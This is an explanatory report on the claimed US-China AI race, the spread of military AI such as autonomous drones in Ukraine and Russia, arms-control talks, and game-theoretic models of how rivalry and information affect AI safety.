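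Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In the United States, supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI argued that without it the country would lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

Companies can benefit from saying something true, so none of this proves that the claim about China is false. But they use it to support opposite policies, which makes their argument weak evidence about what Beijing is doing. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and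 you can get it done".

### Money and interests on both sides

Many of those who promote the race stand to gain from it. Palantir and Scale AI pushed for more military spending on AI to counter China and won large defence contracts. Jacob Helberg, who served on the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI, also advised Palantir's chief executive and later joined the State Department. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay calling for a huge build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it helps them win government support. The institute also has an interest in this debate, since it campaigns against those firms'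 power.

The sceptics also have interests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, which is easier to argue for if China isn't racing. The sceptical case also depends on fewer people than it seems. The Transformer article is largely based on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper the article's author wrote with three others, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Chan and Sheehan therefore matter as separate sources, although both read many of the same Chinese documents.

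Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded both people who helped build the case for containing China and people who now criticise it. The foundation, which is concerned with global catastrophic risks, is Transformer's main funder. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which, according to Transformer, helped shape Biden's strategy of restricting chips. Chan co-wrote a RAND report on Chinese AI policy in 2025.

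Companies can also profit from the view that China poses little threat. Nvidia, for example, would sell more chips if Washington were less worried about a Chinese AGI. Evidence that anyone can check, such as the Chinese texts and chip purchases, therefore deserves more weight than either side's account of Beijing's intentions.

### How a false belief could start a race

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) builds on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning about describing AI development as a race. It argues that this description alone makes safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

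In the earlier security dilemma example, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose officials in Washington put that chance at 70 per cent, and an AI company then tells them that China is racing. If the company would say this whether or not it was true, the claim gives them no evidence, and they should keep their estimate at 70 per cent.

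But suppose officials think they are twice as likely to hear the message if China is racing. The odds that Beijing is holding back then fall from 7:3 to 7:6, a probability of about 54 per cent. If they treat a second company's message the same way, the odds fall to 7:12, or 37 per cent. The officials now prefer to build, although they have learned nothing about China. Denials from Beijing deserve similar caution, because Chinese diplomats would probably deny racing whether or not China was doing so.

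Chip controls, large data centres and an American plan for global dominance then give Beijing real reasons to react. If it responded with a national AGI programme, the original mistaken belief that China was racing would appear to have been right.

Some evidence supports parts of this process. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. China's chip programme is stronger evidence, because American restrictions helped turn a long-standing goal into a national priority. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect".

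Neither case shows that China has started racing to AGI. American restrictions gave Beijing a practical reason to make its own chips, whatever it believed about AGI. But to spend heavily on AGI, Chinese leaders would have to believe that it was possible and valuable. American talk about AGI might help convince them, but so might the success of the models.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a false belief that fed an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many American officials and politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the country was falling behind in long-range missiles. Under some forecasts, the Soviets would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead.

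The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union also had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by the end of the decade, although its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis and its own military ambitions probably contributed to this build-up.

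As with AI, the country that feared falling behind was in the lead, and some of the loudest warnings came from people who wanted to build more. Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies' lobbying today to past cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

But the missile gap was mainly a mistake about Soviet capabilities. Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones, and the dispute is over what China's government wants. Satellites could count missile sites, but they can't show whether a data centre's chips are training an AGI or answering customers' questions. An American mistake about Beijing's aims could therefore last longer than the missile gap did.

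Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he didn't have. Chinese leaders, by contrast, have done little to suggest they are close to AGI. But they would have reason to play down a real programme, so their silence is only modest evidence that none exists.

American missile production also depended on government orders, so better intelligence could in principle have reduced it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing for customers and investment. If all US policymakers became convinced that China's government was not racing, these companies would lose an argument against regulation but would still have commercial reasons to hurry.

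## Is military AI spread more widely than frontier AI?

Military AI is spread much more widely than frontier AI because many weapons need only a small, cheap model. Ukraine and Russia, for example, both use AI-guided drones in large numbers, although neither has a company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic.

A neural network small enough to run on a drone's onboard computer can recognise a tank. Large general-purpose models are more useful for breaking into an enemy's networks, sorting intelligence and planning operations. Limits on frontier models and data-centre chips could therefore affect military hacking and planning, but they have little effect on drones.

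### Drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones began as remote-controlled aircraft. A pilot watches a video feed and steers by radio, so the enemy can stop the drone by jamming the signal. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software follows it, even if the radio link fails. Other software navigates without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored maps.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Smart weapons*, counts more than 70 systems in use that rely on AI and computer vision, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones. Combat footage for training military AI is scarce, and a country at war has more of it than Google does. The ministry lets developers train their models on 5 million labelled images from the battlefield.

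Ukrainian manufacturers seem to have found it fairly easy to make AI lethal, although James Lewis wrote for CEPA that AI is a software tool and "not easily made lethal". *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial in which seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven succeeded in at least two of three attempts. The ministry also says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in less than a year, but doesn't give the starting number.

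The table compares three drones for which production or use figures exist.

| Drone | Used by | What the AI does | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornet | Ukraine | Detects, tracks and attacks targets | More than 10,000 used in about three months of 2026 |
| Shrike with Skynode S | Ukraine | Guides the drone on its final approach | 50,000 on order, with deliveries from July 2026 |
| V2U | Russia | Searches for and selects targets | As many as 30 to 50 a day in May 2025 |

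Foreign companies and governments supply many of Ukraine's drones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the Hornet comes from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A defence source told Rozouvan that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance. Janes reports that the German government is paying for Shrike drones, which combine a Ukrainian aircraft with a Swiss-American company's guidance system.

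### Who chooses the target

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human always makes the final decision to strike. That may be its policy, but the technology doesn't guarantee it. If a drone can find and attack a vehicle by itself, a software change could let it do so without a person's approval.

Russia has probably removed that step already. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Soldiers also saw V2Us choose targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise each other.

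Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Still, the missing radio is hard to explain if a pilot was supposed to approve each strike. The estimate of 30 to 50 a day comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS says Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

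The V2U also shows that such a weapon needs little hardware. Ukrainian intelligence found that it uses a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and other machines (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Among 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, CSIS found that American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors. The US government can require licences for sales of tens of thousands of data-centre chips, but it has much less control over commercial electronics that dealers can resell in small batches.

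### Turkey, Israel and China

Weapons that attack without an operator's approval are older than today's AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. It doesn't need machine learning because it can locate a radar from the signals the radar transmits. Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s.

In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drone could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer says an operator must approve each attack, although the drone is often called the first autonomous weapon to attack people.

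Israel has also used AI to suggest targets for people to approve. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, a person technically made each decision but had little chance to catch a mistake.

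China makes its own attack drones and supplies parts for others. In 2024 it displayed the Feilong-300D, a copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Chinese companies have also supplied antennas, radios and jet engines for Russia's version of the Shahed. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco advertised a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's AI to drive itself on support missions. This advertisement is weak evidence of what the Chinese army can do, and China has not fought a recent war that would have let outsiders inspect its wrecked weapons.

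### What armies want from frontier models

The US military buys directly from the leading AI companies. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even at their maximum, the contracts total less than 0.1 per cent of one year's defence budget. They matter mainly because they give the military access to models that cost the companies billions of dollars to develop.

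In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI, which said its own terms contained similar limits, quickly reached an agreement for classified work. When a few companies control the best models, each has some power to set conditions, but a government can use the competition between them to weaken that power.

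China's army appears to want the same kind of help. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy but not whether it received a working system, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to be public. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a military unit could also use them without issuing a tender.

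CSIS finds that Russian developers adapt foreign models (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek) for government and military use instead of training large models from scratch. The Russian government plans to expand the country's AI computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. If that figure uses the number format common in AI training, the target equals the capacity of only about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

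A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for much military work, such as translating intercepted messages or summarising reports. Hacking is different because the two sides compete to find the same flaws. The side whose model finds a flaw first can exploit or repair it before the other side knows it exists. American models' large lead on hacking tests is therefore more likely to matter in a conflict than their smaller lead in science.

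### Reaction or parallel modernisation?

Russia and Ukraine are in a literal arms race, in which each changes its weapons in response to the other's. For example, Ukraine jams the satellite signals that the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed drone, uses to navigate. A receiver can cancel interference from one fewer source than it has antennas, so one with four antennas can resist three jammers. According to CSIS, Russia moved from four antennas in 2023 to eight by January 2025 and 16 by that March. When Ukrainian interceptor drones became a greater threat, Russia fitted a jet engine that doubled the Geran's top speed.

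Jamming gives the Russian and Ukrainian armies a reason to use AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes an active technological race between them, partly to get around jamming and reduce the need for human operators. Ukraine is also developing automated interceptors to stop Russia's Geran drones. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said some devices already had part of the necessary technology.

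It is harder to tell whether the United States and China are reacting to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, described arms races with an equation that helps to separate the possibilities. In a simplified form, if *A* and *B* are the sizes of two states' arsenals, then

growth in *A* = *kB* − *cA* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly the first state responds to the second, *c* is the burden of maintaining its existing arsenal, and *g* represents reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's arsenal, such as cheaper technology. In an arms race, *k* is well above zero for both states. If they are only modernising in parallel, *k* is close to zero and *g* accounts for most of the buildup.

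Both arsenals grow whether or not the two countries are reacting to each other, so rising budgets can't settle the question. A better test is to look at how one country responds when the other's buildup changes for an unrelated reason. If China doubled its drone orders because a new factory had cut the price, and the Pentagon then increased its own orders beyond what it had already planned, that would suggest a reaction. A Chinese drone built to defeat a particular American jammer would also be stronger evidence than a general-purpose one, as would a purchasing document that named the American system the purchase was meant to counter.

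The available evidence about American and Chinese drones points more towards parallel modernisation than an arms race. Both countries copied the Shahed, an Iranian design already proven in other countries' wars. The Chinese tenders that mention DeepSeek also show interest in a new tool that an army might want whatever its rivals did. But the American chip controls are partly a response to China's military, and fear of falling behind affects other governments too. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in February 2026 that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that this made progress in AI more urgent, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

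### Crises and nuclear weapons

Military AI could make a crisis more dangerous by leaving leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues warn that faster, more automated warfare could lead governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Time matters because even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000. Even if it never misses a real attack, only about 1 per cent of its warnings would be genuine. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. For an automatic launch system to reach the same judgment, someone would have had to program that reasoning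 in advance.

The Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent, was designed to make retaliation possible if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it was only partly automatic, because officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Such a system can reduce the pressure to launch early, since leaders who are confident of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real. But an error could start a war after the people able to correct it had lost contact.

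Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make some decisions more rational, but they point out that models can miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy might find ways to manipulate the models. They also note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they had the advantage and become more willing to fight.

Concentrating frontier AI in one country could increase nuclear risk. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a nuclear state relies on to survive a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might automate its nuclear response, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground would be the most tempted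 to do so. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is not legally binding and does not cover the other nuclear powers.

### The 2026 summit and the Geneva talks

Governments discussed military AI in two forums in 2026 but agreed on no binding rules in either. The first was the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Its declaration contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and thorough testing. The Straits Times reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed that day, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document.

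The declaration was not legally binding and did not oppose military AI. The first paragraph of REAIM (2026) says that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries that had endorsed it by July, including Ukraine and Turkey but not Russia, Israel or India.

The second forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The following month, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

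Those negotiations did not begin when the members met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting work on binding rules. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries backed such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. The conference also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

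The members instead gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

Some observers want the willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty reduced the use and trade of landmines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to check. An inspector can identify a landmine by looking at it, but two drones that look identical might run different software, with only one needing a person's permission to attack.

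### Would limits on frontier AI slow the military race?

The concentration of frontier AI does little to limit the race in autonomous weapons. If American companies stopped training larger models tomorrow, Ukrainian manufacturers could still deliver drones that hit moving vehicles, and Russia could still build its V2U drone. Their progress depends mainly on battlefield data, cheap electronics and factories. A pause might slow them slightly by denying their engineers better programming tools, but the existing models would remain available.

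The American lead in frontier AI limits hacking and other military uses of frontier models more than it limits other military AI. It mostly delays these uses, because other armies can adapt open-weight models that are months behind the best American ones. The delay could matter if a new model brought a large jump in hacking ability. A pause that applied only to American companies would shrink the lead as the followers caught up. If Chinese developers paused too, other armies would have fewer new models to adapt.

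Governments could therefore agree to slow frontier AI without giving up the drones they already use, which might make them more willing to agree. They would still need separate rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules would have to cover Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and Israel as well as the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

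## How do the number of rivals and the size of the lead affect safety?

Whether AI development is global or concentrated affects safety through two quantities: how many developers could be first to build a very powerful AI, and how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up. Having more rivals doesn't always mean having a smaller lead. Twenty companies might be trying to build AGI with one of them three years ahead, or only two serious contenders might be a week apart.

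A developer with a long lead can use some of that time for testing, but one with a rival right behind might lose first place by running the same tests. Economists and AI researchers have written mathematical models of this choice. The models are useful for working out which conditions would push developers to take risks, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

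### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed a simple model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

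A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

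*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same formula but leaves out most of these steps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, arrive at it again as a special case of a more general model.

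With a gap of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

These numbers are easier to understand as time. Complete safety uses up one unit of capability, so a gap of 0.2 is a lead long enough to take a fifth of the possible precautions. If taking every precaution would need ten months, the leader is two months ahead. It spends those two months on safety when *e* = 1, but can spend four when *e* = 0.5. In the second case, the follower could still win, but only with half the leader's level of safety, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

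### Adding more teams

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Extra teams raise the risk because they make a close contest at the top more likely.

Suppose each team draws its capability at random from the range 0 to 1. On average, *n* random points divide that range into *n* + 1 equal parts, so the expected gap between the top two teams is 1/(*n* + 1). When *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so average safety is also 1/(*n* + 1). This agrees with the paper's formula for the risk of disaster, 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where μ is the highest possible capability. The formula holds when μ is no greater than *e*, and the paper has a longer one for other cases.

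Armstrong and colleagues show their results as curves. Putting μ = 1 into their formulas gives these average chances of avoiding a disaster:

| Number of teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |

Halving the enmity among five teams does about as much for safety as cutting their number to two.

The teams themselves do worse when they cannot commit to complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a formula for each team's expected payoff before it knows its capability. With two teams and *e* = 1, that payoff is one sixth. If both could commit to complete safety, each would have an even chance of a success worth 1, so its expected payoff would be one half.

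The 37 countries with AGI projects should not be counted as 37 rivals in the formula, which assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range. A small project in a country with few AI chips is less likely than OpenAI to match Google, and adding it to the field would not change the leader's choice.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but the effect depends on which teams merge. Suppose the top three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the top two merged and stayed at 0.9, their lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.4. But if the two followers merged and reached 0.85, the lead would shrink to 0.05 and the race would become more dangerous. A group of middle powers that pooled its resources could also make the race more dangerous if it got close enough to the leader.

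### Sharing the danger among more firms

More rivals can also increase the danger when nobody has a lead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Racing can still be rational for a single firm because the others would continue if it stopped.

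UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that the model assumes firms see enormous value in being first. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI has no finish line, being first is less valuable and the pressure to neglect safety is weaker. But firms act on how valuable they believe being first is, and several of their leaders believe it is very valuable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem with three labs. They go through a period in which AI speeds up its own development, from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, but a lab that speeds up considers only its own third of the added expected loss, and it gains a better chance of winning the commercial prize. In the model, racing labs finish the period in 18 months, with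 a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the commercial rivalry so that the labs race at that speed. The model therefore estimates how much slower the labs would jointly choose to go if rivalry explains their speed, but it doesn't show that rivalry is the explanation.

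Adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make a firm rush to release a product, but can also make it wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experience. Firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar. That is a bad sign for frontier AI, where the leading companies all build on the transformer and hire from the same group of researchers.

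### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information about teams' capabilities can be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two examples with two teams each.

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
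|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because teams can't tell whether they need to cut corners. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts corners, but a strong team expects to win anyway and can be careful. When all capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if its rival is close. But a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful, which is why public information is safer than private information in the second example.

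Private information also changes how the number of teams affects safety. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Today's developers know much more, and public benchmarks rank their models within days of release, although companies keep their unreleased models largely private.

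In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Their formula for the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*Δ*k*))

where *m* is the decisiveness, Δ*k* is the leader's advantage after subtracting what each side spends on safety, and the "e" is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. An advantage of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

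More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In the main numerical example, public information is safer than private information when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and riskier when it is above that. At *m* = 6, a competitor with an advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

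Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these results with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's secret nuclear programme (lower risk) | American and Soviet long-range missiles (higher risk) |
| **Public information** | The space race (higher risk) | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (lower risk) |

The missile gap of the late 1950s fits the argument well, because the Americans hurried to build more missiles when they couldn't see how few the Soviets had. South Africa's secrecy may have kept its neighbours from starting their own programmes. But the researchers chose the four cases as illustrations, one for each combination, and the cases differ in much more than information. The space race, for example, put astronauts at risk rather than whole countries.

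The atomic bomb is a similar case. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and had become secretive and quick to spend. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this change to the race becoming more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the change without any model.

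Their paper also relaxes Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company in second place also trains and runs powerful models. When the loser can cause a disaster too, each side's precautions partly protect its rival, so each has less reason to take them. The risk is highest when winner and loser contribute equally to it.

Openness looks better when rivals can keep responding to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk disaster. Each may hold back if it expects the other to catch up as soon as it speeds ahead. But if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival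 reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

AI companies release new models every few months, so their situation is closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh describe than to a single race. That favours letting rivals know about unreleased models, at least while no single step is likely to settle the contest. If a decisive step were near, the earlier warning about close rivals would matter more.

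### Followers who give up and followers who gamble

Economists have long studied similar contests in models of companies racing for a patent. According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, 1980s models in which firms watch each other's progress covered pre-emption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards. In these models, close rivals typically try hardest, and a firm that falls far behind may give up.

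Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and an extra research team costs $10 million. If two firms are level, the team might raise either firm's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth $20 million, so both hire one. For a firm that is far behind, the same team might add only five points, worth $5 million, so it stops spending. The leader can then spend less too. But a distant follower will stay in the race if a single discovery could put it ahead.

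The main loss in most patent races is the money that losing firms waste on research. In an AI race, a firm that tries harder may also neglect safety, so a follower that gives up makes everyone safer. But a follower in AI has less reason to give up than a firm that has lost a patent, because it can still sell a model slightly worse than the leader's.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a follower can be more dangerous than a rival level with the leader. In their model, two states gradually learn how to build a powerful technology. Each can deploy the technology early or wait until it understands it better. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both. A state that has learned more can reach the same performance with less risk.

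A one-round version shows when a follower would gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. Losing costs it *e*, and a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys early, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Deploying early is then the better choice when

*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*)

If *w* is 30 per cent and *d* is 10 per cent, the follower will gamble whenever its enmity, *e*, is above 0.25. If the follower is so weak that *w* is only 2 per cent, it will gamble only if *e* is above 0.83, which means it dislikes losing almost as much as a disaster.

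The full model gives the same pattern. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower waits, and the danger comes when it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower neglects safety at once, and the shared risk falls if it catches up because it then has a chance of winning more safely. The same holds with more than two states, although some of those results come only from numerical examples.

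This appears to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where a smaller gap always increases the danger if capabilities are public. In that model, capabilities are fixed and the leader can always be just careless enough to stop the follower from winning. In the newer model by Stafford and colleagues, the follower has a real chance to win from behind, and a reason to wait if it expects to learn more. The newer model is more realistic on this point, because AI developers do keep learning and have often overtaken each other, but it also depends on more assumptions about how risky each choice is.

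*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, but that in some cases the leader would pause while the follower raced.

Better safety techniques can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, with *e* = 0.3, states hold back when their most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk. If research cut that risk to 16 per cent, both would deploy that version at every stage, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise. Further research would eventually bring it down again.

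Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race between two companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to study AI models, sets out the rules. In each round, safe development moves a company forward one step, while unsafe development moves it one and a half but raises its risk of a setback. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end takes the prize.

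Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment is more consistent with followers gambling than with followers giving up. But a follower in this game could make up half a step every round, and a setback affected only the player who took the risk. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what people would do if a gamble could harm everyone, or if they were hopelessly behind.

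### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only one kind of player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a race between two equal players and compares it to the race between the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be involved too. An American company competes with other American companies while its government competes with China's. That government could urge its companies on, or it could hold them all back at once, which no player in the Armstrong model can do.

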